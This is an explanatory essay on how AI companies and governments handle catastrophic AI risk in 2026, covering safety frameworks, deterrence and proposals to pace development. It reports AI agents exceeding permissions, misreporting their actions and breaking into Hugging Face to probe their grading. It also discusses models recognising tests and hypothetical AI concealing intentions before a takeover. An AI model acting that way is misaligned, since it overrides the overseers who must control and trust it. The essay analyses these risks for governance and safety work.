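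AI could also help organised groups and state programmes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI mainly gives lone attackers information and that the physical work still holds them back, but that an organised group can combine AI's advice with its members' skills and equipment. A state programme may improve relatively less, because its scientists are already skilled, yet even a small improvement there could do more harm than a large one for an amateur. Trials on beginners don't measure how much AI helps either groups or state programmes.

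## Company safeguards improved by trial and error, and AI that could defeat them

AI companies rely on tests like these to decide how much protection a new model needs. They compare the results with a danger threshold they set earlier, add safeguards to match, release the model and fix whatever goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework of this kind in 2025. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer in a similar way. But a company can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it and the damage is not too severe for the company to try again. Critics doubt that these conditions will still hold as AI becomes more capable.

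### Testing, thresholds and safeguards

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and covers four kinds of danger. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should be able to show.

| Dangerous capability | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its classifiers, access controls and rewards for finding jailbreaks at least as strong as now | Individuals and small teams don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
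| Replacing the few experts who could design a new weapon of this kind | Apply the same protections to more kinds of request and advise governments on detection | The same is true of well-funded teams |
| Sabotage by an AI system that an organisation relies on heavily | Report on its models' behaviour and how it monitors them | AI systems won't do lasting damage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
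| Dramatically speeding up research, including AI research | Log and analyse all critical AI development work, and look for much stronger security | Even state-backed teams and malicious employees can't use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic hopes to meet the standards in the last column but doesn't promise to do so if its competitors don't.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar systems. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing one.

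Trial and error can steadily improve safeguards. Anthropic used to rely heavily on paid outsiders to find ways past its classifiers for biological weapons. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding at least as many serious weaknesses by its own methods as these hundreds of people combined. It built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early.

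But some failures go unnoticed. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that had gone undetected for eleven months. The company raised its estimate of the risk, though only to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the disclosure. It was releasing models and learning from experience throughout that time, but it couldn't learn from this failure until it found the gap.

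### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 this process stopped a major release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was meant to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its permissions and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

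This is good evidence that a leading company will give up a planned launch when its tests find a problem. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did is dangerous to leave unsupervised, and customers would have used this one without supervision.

Still, the cancellation was a fairly easy case. OpenAI could go on selling the previous model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling would have been much harder if the problem had taken a year to fix and a competitor had been about to launch. OpenAI was also applying its own standards, and a company with lower ones could have released the same model. Most importantly, GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved where testers could see it.

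### Where a sudden jump breaks the loop

A model can pass several thresholds between one assessment and the next. In an example from Anthropic's policy, more computing power and better methods together multiply a developer's effective resources by 9 in a year. If progress were twice as fast, they would multiply by 81. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months. In six months, effective resources would grow threefold at the original pace and ninefold at the doubled pace. If each threefold increase brought a new dangerous ability, one would appear between reports at the original pace and two at the doubled pace.

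Anthropic also publishes an assessment with each new model. If it decides that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an extra analysis. These rules help, but the 30 days begin only once the company has recognised the danger. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety margin, so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached a threshold. It dropped that figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to determine how large the margin should be.

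Tests can also become too easy to show whether a model is just above a threshold or far beyond it. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. The company's judgement that the model couldn't easily replace its junior researchers therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

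A model may also behave better in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish the two. Suppose that an agent takes a seriously unauthorised action in one of every 10,000 real tasks. Testers who try 30,000 realistic tasks have a 5% chance of missing the problem. But if the agent recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 3,000 tests can reveal the problem, and the chance of missing it rises to 74%. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would take about 100 seriously unauthorised actions a day.

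Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Among other limitations, the company says that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

Rules about release don't control a model that its developer is already using. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and its researchers were using the more capable one, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering work. In its August report, Anthropic assessed Model 2 and judged the risk to be low. But it also disclosed an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

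Internal use matters because a misaligned model could do a lot of damage inside an AI company. Anthropic warns in its policy that such a model might manipulate how the company trains its successors, or tamper with evidence about their safety. A test just before release would be too late to prevent this, and might rely on the corrupted evidence. In October, Anthropic accepted that rules about releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with rules about the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

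### When the safeguards aren't ready

If a model passes a threshold before its safeguards are ready, the obvious response is to wait. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came close to requiring this. It allowed the company to store or release a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If the safeguards were late, Anthropic had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until they were ready.

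Anthropic abandoned that approach in February 2026. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors but can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also commits to a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

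Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that by making the change, Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The research group GovAI replies, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that honesty about a company's constraints is better than a commitment it won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. For someone relying on safeguards to contain a jump, the reason for the change matters more than the broken promise. Anthropic concluded that a company can't be counted on to wait for its safeguards if its competitors don't wait for theirs.

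Anthropic reached its threshold for faster AI research in November. Under its policy, the threshold is met if the company sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and AI's own contribution is plausibly the main cause. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

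Outsiders had suspected this earlier. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold, and METR thought the company's July models might have done so. If that is right, any precautions that depended on Anthropic's decision came months late, though the delay may have done no harm.

The safeguards are more worrying, because Anthropic has reached this threshold while still working out how to provide some of the protection it thinks the threshold calls for. It thinks a developer at this threshold should probably have security strong enough to keep out well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Its plan includes concrete steps, such as closer monitoring of its AI development, but for this level of security Anthropic promises only research into how to achieve it.

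### The argument that there is only one chance

Companies could fix many of these problems by testing more often, monitoring their internal agents and starting work on safeguards earlier. Some critics think trial and error would fail anyway, because the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would leave no chance to improve the safeguards and try again.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very capable AI, made part of this argument in 2022, calling it the "sharp left turn". Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work in many new areas at once, while the training that made it behave well will not carry over. The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people invented contraception once they were intelligent enough. An AI might similarly behave well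 while its abilities are limited, then pursue something its developers never intended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers have to make an AI safe before it is powerful enough to take over, but they can't find out for certain whether they succeeded until it has that power. The book compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but nobody can go and repair it if it fails unexpectedly in space.

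A simple calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose AI could go catastrophically wrong in *k* different ways. Let *w* be the chance that a given fault first shows itself in a failure people can recover from, and *a* the chance that developers then fix it properly. If the faults are independent, and any fault that isn't fixed eventually causes irreversible harm, the chance of getting through all of them is

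$$P(\text{no irreversible failure}) = (w \times a)^{k}$$

The table uses invented numbers and assumes ten possible faults.

| Faults that give a recoverable warning | Warnings that lead to a proper fix | Chance of getting through all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 32% |
| 90% | 100% | 35% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.1% |

So it isn't enough that faults usually give a warning first, or that companies usually respond. The formula is pessimistic in some ways, since fixing one fault may fix others and society might survive a fault that nobody fixes. People can also change both probabilities. Amodei similarly rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold back a model when something seems wrong.

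The one-chance argument needs four things to be true:

- AI will become powerful enough to cause a failure that people can't reverse.
- Safety methods that worked on weaker systems will fail on that one.
- The AI won't give itself away beforehand.
- Nothing outside the company will stop it.

It is easier to believe that AI could do irreversible harm than it was in 2022, because models can now break into a well-protected test network without help. But an AI that wanted to keep control would also need electricity, chips, and people or machines to maintain them, and no test so far has come close to showing that a model could secure all of these. The lack of such a result is only weak evidence against the argument, which is about future systems and requires only one of them to be powerful enough.

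The evidence on whether safety methods will stop working is mixed. Anthropic's case that its new models are safe rests partly on having found no severe hidden misalignment in earlier ones. This is reasonable when each model is a modest improvement on the last, as Anthropic thinks Model 2 was, but much less so after a large jump. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that behaviour can get worse from one generation to the next, but OpenAI's existing tests still found the problem, so it doesn't show the kind of collapse that Soares predicted. The evolutionary analogy is also a single case, and natural selection couldn't inspect people's brains or change its methods in anticipation of contraception.

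An AI might well hide its intentions until a takeover was likely to succeed. But waiting is risky if its developer may replace it within months, so it might have to make an attempt with poor odds, which would warn people. The risk of replacement therefore makes the first attempt less likely to succeed, although an AI that expected its successor to share its goals could still wait.

In its August report, Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If one did, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe. The argument for safety therefore depends mainly on such misalignment being absent.

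Safeguards get harder to judge as AI does more of the safety work. Anthropic warns in its policy that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might be able to manipulate the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. That can be a useful extra check on human mistakes, but it would offer little reassurance if Claude were the system at fault.

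### Whether friendly AI could stop hostile AI

If a dangerous AI escaped its developer's control, other AI systems might still stop it. They could look for intruders, repair software, track suspicious payments and help officials decide how to respond. Defenders might also have many more chips and models than the attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, so this kind of defence is already practical against an opponent of similar ability.

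A hostile AI could ignore the law, which would give it an important advantage over defenders. It could copy itself onto stolen computers and pay people with stolen money. A defensive AI's owner would be liable if the AI broke into someone else's data centre to delete those copies. The AI would need the data centre owner's permission or police powers, and those powers might end at the border. If the hostile AI gained influence legally, such as by running profitable businesses, defenders might have no legal grounds to act until it was too late.

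The law helps defenders too. They can work openly with banks, internet providers and the police, while a fugitive AI has to avoid attention. Governments could also give defensive AI special powers in an emergency. But an AI with permission to enter any computer would be dangerous if it were misaligned, or if the officials who controlled it wanted to seize power. A government would have to set up those powers and the checks on them in advance, because an attack might be over before a parliament could vote.

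The attacker would have another advantage if an AI could take over by succeeding in any one of six areas, perhaps hacking, biological weapons or manipulating people. Layered defence works when the attacker has to beat every layer, but in this case a strong defence in one area would not protect the other five. If defenders had a 95% chance of holding each area, and the outcomes were independent, the AI would win in at least one of them about 26% of the time.

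How serious this is depends on whether success in any single area really is enough. An AI that excelled at hacking might still need people to run power stations for it, which would give defenders another chance to stop it. A biological weapon is more worrying, because it could do irreversible harm without the AI having to control anything afterwards. It would therefore make sense for defenders to concentrate on the few areas where a single success would be enough.

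This also assumes that the defensive AI reliably works for the defenders and is about as capable as the attacker. If both came from similar training, they might share flaws, as correlated layers do. An attacker far more capable than the defenders could find methods that nobody had prepared for. Defensive AI could therefore give developers useful time against systems not much stronger than it is, but they can't treat it as a substitute for making the strongest systems safe.

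### The reply that dangerous behaviour shows itself early

Kapoor and Narayanan's "continuity hypothesis" is that dangerous behaviour appears while AI systems are still too weak to do serious harm, so people have a chance to respond. They reject the idea of a single decisive test. Their main evidence comes from this year's incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents. The same month, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test by AISI, which says no harm resulted.

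Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents in such incidents were far from causing a catastrophe and were bad at covering their tracks. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was fairly small. In their view, this is how society learns to manage a new technology.

They also think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Many security professionals blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers saw the incident as a failure of alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept parts of both views but think an extra dollar would do more good if developers spent it on control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it is misaligned. Control is a sensible way to prepare for a jump because it doesn't require developers to know the agent's goals in advance.

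They don't claim that existing methods will be enough for future agents. They want investment in research on controlling more capable agents, in turning existing research into tools developers can easily use, and in changes within companies to make sure people use those tools. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism that control can keep pace with capability is a forecast, and its weakest part may be the assumption that companies will do what is needed. They admit that in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. These concessions are significant because a jump in hacking ability inside a careless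 company is close to what their critics fear.

### How both sides use the same incident

The Hugging Face break-in supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that faults give warnings. The agents were trying to find out how the evaluation graded them, not waiting for a chance to take over the world, and their clumsy attempt exposed a problem that developers can now work on. If most misaligned systems behave like this, *w* in the formula above is high.

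People who believe the one-chance argument can accept all of that and still find the incident alarming. OpenAI had strong reasons to use the existing precautions and didn't, which suggests that *a*, the chance that developers deal with a known problem properly, may be low. In the table above, even a small drop in *a* made a large difference. Two months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence that companies are becoming more careful, but it is only one case.

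The incident is also weak evidence about an AI that is good at hiding. People hear about the agents that get caught, so the known ones will look clumsy even if others are not. Even some of the clumsy ones took a while to come to light. OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository before they broke into Hugging Face, but the public learned of the first attack only in September.

Companies could help settle this disagreement by recording and publishing how long they take to notice each unauthorised action by an agent. If they catch more capable agents just as quickly, the case for continuity becomes stronger. If detection takes longer with each generation, developers will have less reason to expect that they will notice the next serious fault while it is still small.

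## Slowing development, restricting access and deterrence as additions to defence

In most of the earlier examples, defences failed because a capability arrived before the protection did, or because it reached someone the developer's safeguards didn't cover. Critics want to add three measures to make those failures less likely. Slowing development would delay dangerous capabilities and give everyone longer to prepare. Restricting access would keep a capability away from most attackers once it exists. Deterrence would discourage a government from racing ahead while others hold back.

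### Amodei's plan to pace development

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that protective work can keep up. In September, Amodei proposed three steps towards it, not necessarily in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The last two steps depend on the evaluators, because a company has little reason to slow down in return for a competitor's promise that nobody can verify.

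Amodei wants the extra time mainly for alignment research. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a network, and compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. He argues that with another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

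This argument is strongest for loss of control. The three steps would also give a water utility more time, but the utility would have to use it for its own repairs, which the steps do not fund.

In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
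| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Make every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
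| Pacing the frontier | Block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match |

The power to block training goes furthest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry, calls it close to a licence to train. Unlike rules about release, it would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, which helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues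 in its own systems. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

### How much time these measures would gain

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that could do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait to delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company keeps it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

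The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime and the next AI model would start with better ones. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this gain, and all the figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the legal waiting period is also generous, because it is based on a rule that begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

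A two-month delay would still help some defenders. If the hospital in the earlier example had eight months instead of six, it would replace about 33 more of its 400 machines in time and cut its total exposure by about a fifth. But this assumes the rule delays hacking ability as much as it delays automated research, and the rule wouldn't delay the spread of models that already exist.

Several critics think the plan is much too weak. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI needs six more generations to escape human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay this by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the plan. Amodei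 hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". But this works best if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages competitors to build more capable AI faster. Mowshowitz considers that a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

These critics and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If another year or two of research would be enough, modest delays at each generation could provide much of the time researchers need. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

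They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers capability thresholds because they give companies a reason to make their models safer. Lifland prefers caps. Thresholds require someone to judge how dangerous a model is, and the tests have sometimes missed abilities or become too easy. Counting chips is simpler, but a cap would have to be severe. In Cotra's formula, where research depends equally on labour and computing power, cutting the computing power for experiments to a quarter would only halve the rate at which methods improve, and a fourfold increase in research labour from AI would cancel that out.

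### Whether companies can supervise themselves

By the end of November, Anthropic had given employee-like access to three outside organisations: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under the terms it announced in October for six METR staff, Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI reached agreements in November with four groups, including METR. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

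Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors, and that banks listen to them because they fear heavy fines. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. The relationship could end up like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its huge accounting fraud.

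METR's first results partly support both sides. METR had doubts about whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's threshold, which shows that evaluators can reach conclusions that are awkward for their host. But Anthropic could redact key evidence, and METR couldn't have made the company act on a serious problem.

Karpf wrote in September, and the November principles answer part of the objection, since they would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. They don't settle how to keep evaluators from depending on the industry for their next job. Nor do they answer Karpf's broader complaint that Amodei is helping to design the rules for a business he leads and is asking for practices that Anthropic already follows.

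If competing companies agree to slow development, antitrust law may treat them as a cartel for limiting what they produce, so Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption could protect a real safety agreement, but it could also let a few companies divide up the market, so regulators would need to see any agreement and have the power to reject it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly representing the diversity of humanity decide the pace of development, rather than companies or governments.

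So far, the agreements between companies and governments have been voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

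The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

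Shared alerts could help defenders, because a warning about one company's agents might reach another company in time. But neither agreement slows any company's development. OpenAI went further on its own and paused the training of its most capable models in September. On the day of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as companies proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that they did not say who would enforce the limits.

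### Whether rivals would slow down

The most common objection to slowing development is that a careful company or country would let a less careful one overtake it. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying China would catch up. China's government dismissed calls for one as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that restrictions will be hard to maintain until both countries and the main developers are negotiating with each other.

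Parekh reports that Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they alone delayed development by one or two years, they would use up the whole lead. The company with the best model would then lose its chance to find flaws before others could exploit them.

Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by tightening controls on chip exports. He thinks this would leave the United States enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. Slower progress at the frontier might also slow the developers behind it a little, since some of them train their models on the answers of better ones.

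Lifland doubts that this could give researchers the many years he thinks they need. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei also wants talks with China, and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline needs much less trust than a slowdown, because neither side has to give anything up.

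A shared slowdown would require each side to check on the other. Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors would also need to know what the chips inside them were doing. This is a strong reason to develop ways to verify a slowdown before anyone needs them. It is a weaker reason to delay a 14-day wait or a tougher security standard, since either would give up only a small part of the lead.

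### Keeping dangerous capabilities from most people

Safeguards on a model stop working when someone else obtains the model or builds one like it. Nonproliferation aims to prevent this by keeping a dangerous capability from reaching more people or states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, set out three measures, modelled on controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons:

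- Compute security: governments track advanced AI chips, stop smugglers and require features that reveal where a chip is. This makes it harder for terrorists or small hostile states to train or run a powerful model.
- Information security: developers protect the weights of their most capable models against hackers and dishonest employees.
- AI security: developers block malicious requests and check their customers, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

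The measures depend on each other. Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid the developer's classifiers but still needs chips to run the model. If a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, only chip controls remain, and these weaken as models of a given ability need fewer chips to run. A serious nonproliferation policy would therefore probably have to restrict open-weight releases at some level of danger.

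Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to Derek Thompson. Nuclear controls are expensive but work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the most advanced models within months. If safety depends entirely on keeping models scarce, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could remove that protection, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

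The essay also raises a concern about liberty. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on harms that nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of making law. Controls on AI models can do all three. They may also escalate, from licences for new models to bans on open weights and perhaps limits on where researchers may work. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

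Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, which spreads protection across society. They want security experts to use AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want bounties for people who find flaws in systems outside the technology industry. Their example is fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at finding bugs and are free to download, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders.

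This is a good argument against making nonproliferation the main defence, but a few months can matter more than it suggests. Six months made a large difference to the hospital in the earlier example, and a software company might need only one. Fuzzers are also an imperfect comparison, because they find bugs but don't plan and carry out a whole attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has a political weakness. It needs legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of organisations to act on what they learn, whereas a president can restrict a company with an order. They also concede that the US government has a poor record at this slower work, and that in the internet's early years teenagers could for a time knock major websites offline. Some of the organisations that most need resilience may therefore not have it when the next jump comes. Delaying the capability's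 spread would help them most if somebody also paid for their repairs.

### The American restrictions of 2026

The US government tried restricting access in the summer of 2026, after Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

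These events show that a government can quickly restrict a closed model. The models ran on computers that the company or its partners controlled, so nobody had to recover copies from users. The same order would have achieved little against an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days, less than the four weeks the cloud service in the earlier example needed to write and install a repair. In 19 days, the hospital would have replaced about ten of its 400 machines. Early access for the government could help more, if officials spent the 30 days warning the organisations at risk. No public evidence shows whether the restrictions prevented any attacks, so their benefit is hard to judge. The harm is clearer, because customers lost the models for all work, including defence.

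The episode fits Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about process rather well. The government used export controls, an existing power meant for other purposes, and Congress passed no law setting out when the government could withdraw a model. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A company can't design safeguards to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

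A government that can remove a model for safety reasons might also use that power to punish a company. Kapoor and Narayanan point to a real case, the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, although a court in California had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation.

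Amodei wants the government to be able to block models too, but through a defined administrative process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing risk is still too weak. A published standard, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would let people challenge those judgements, though they would not make the judgements correct.

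### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Pacing and nonproliferation both fail if a powerful government decides to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary restraint among governments is hopeless, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret. They instead propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

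The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without inviting its own destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because losing control of the AI would endanger everyone and keeping control might let the state dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone agrees to it.

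A rival would start by spying. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, so that the finished AI performs badly. If that failed, it could openly use malicious software to attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Bombing the data centre would be a later step, and a wider conflict would be the last. A state could try to protect itself by building its data centre underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage the project during construction.

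They don't expect the standoff to remain stable on its own. Governments would have to explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from a service for ordinary customers. AI systems might carry out some inspections and report only whether a project broke the rules, without revealing its secrets.

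A simple calculation shows how reliable the threat must be. Suppose a state gains *V* if its bid for dominance succeeds and loses *L* if a rival stops it. If *d* is the chance that the rival detects the bid in time, and *s* the chance that sabotage then works, the threat deters a state that cares only about the expected result if

$$d \times s \times L > (1 - d \times s) \times V$$

If a rival detects 80% of a state's bids for dominance and successfully sabotages 90% of those it detects, it stops 72% of them. That deters the state only if it values dominance at less than about 2.6 times what it would lose if stopped. If the state values dominance at nine times that loss, the rival has to stop more than 90% of bids to deter it.

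Detection may be the hardest part of deterrence. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, but they can't detect AI improvements that come from better methods. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range. A foreign spy agency would have to make a similar judgement from stolen messages, perhaps within weeks.

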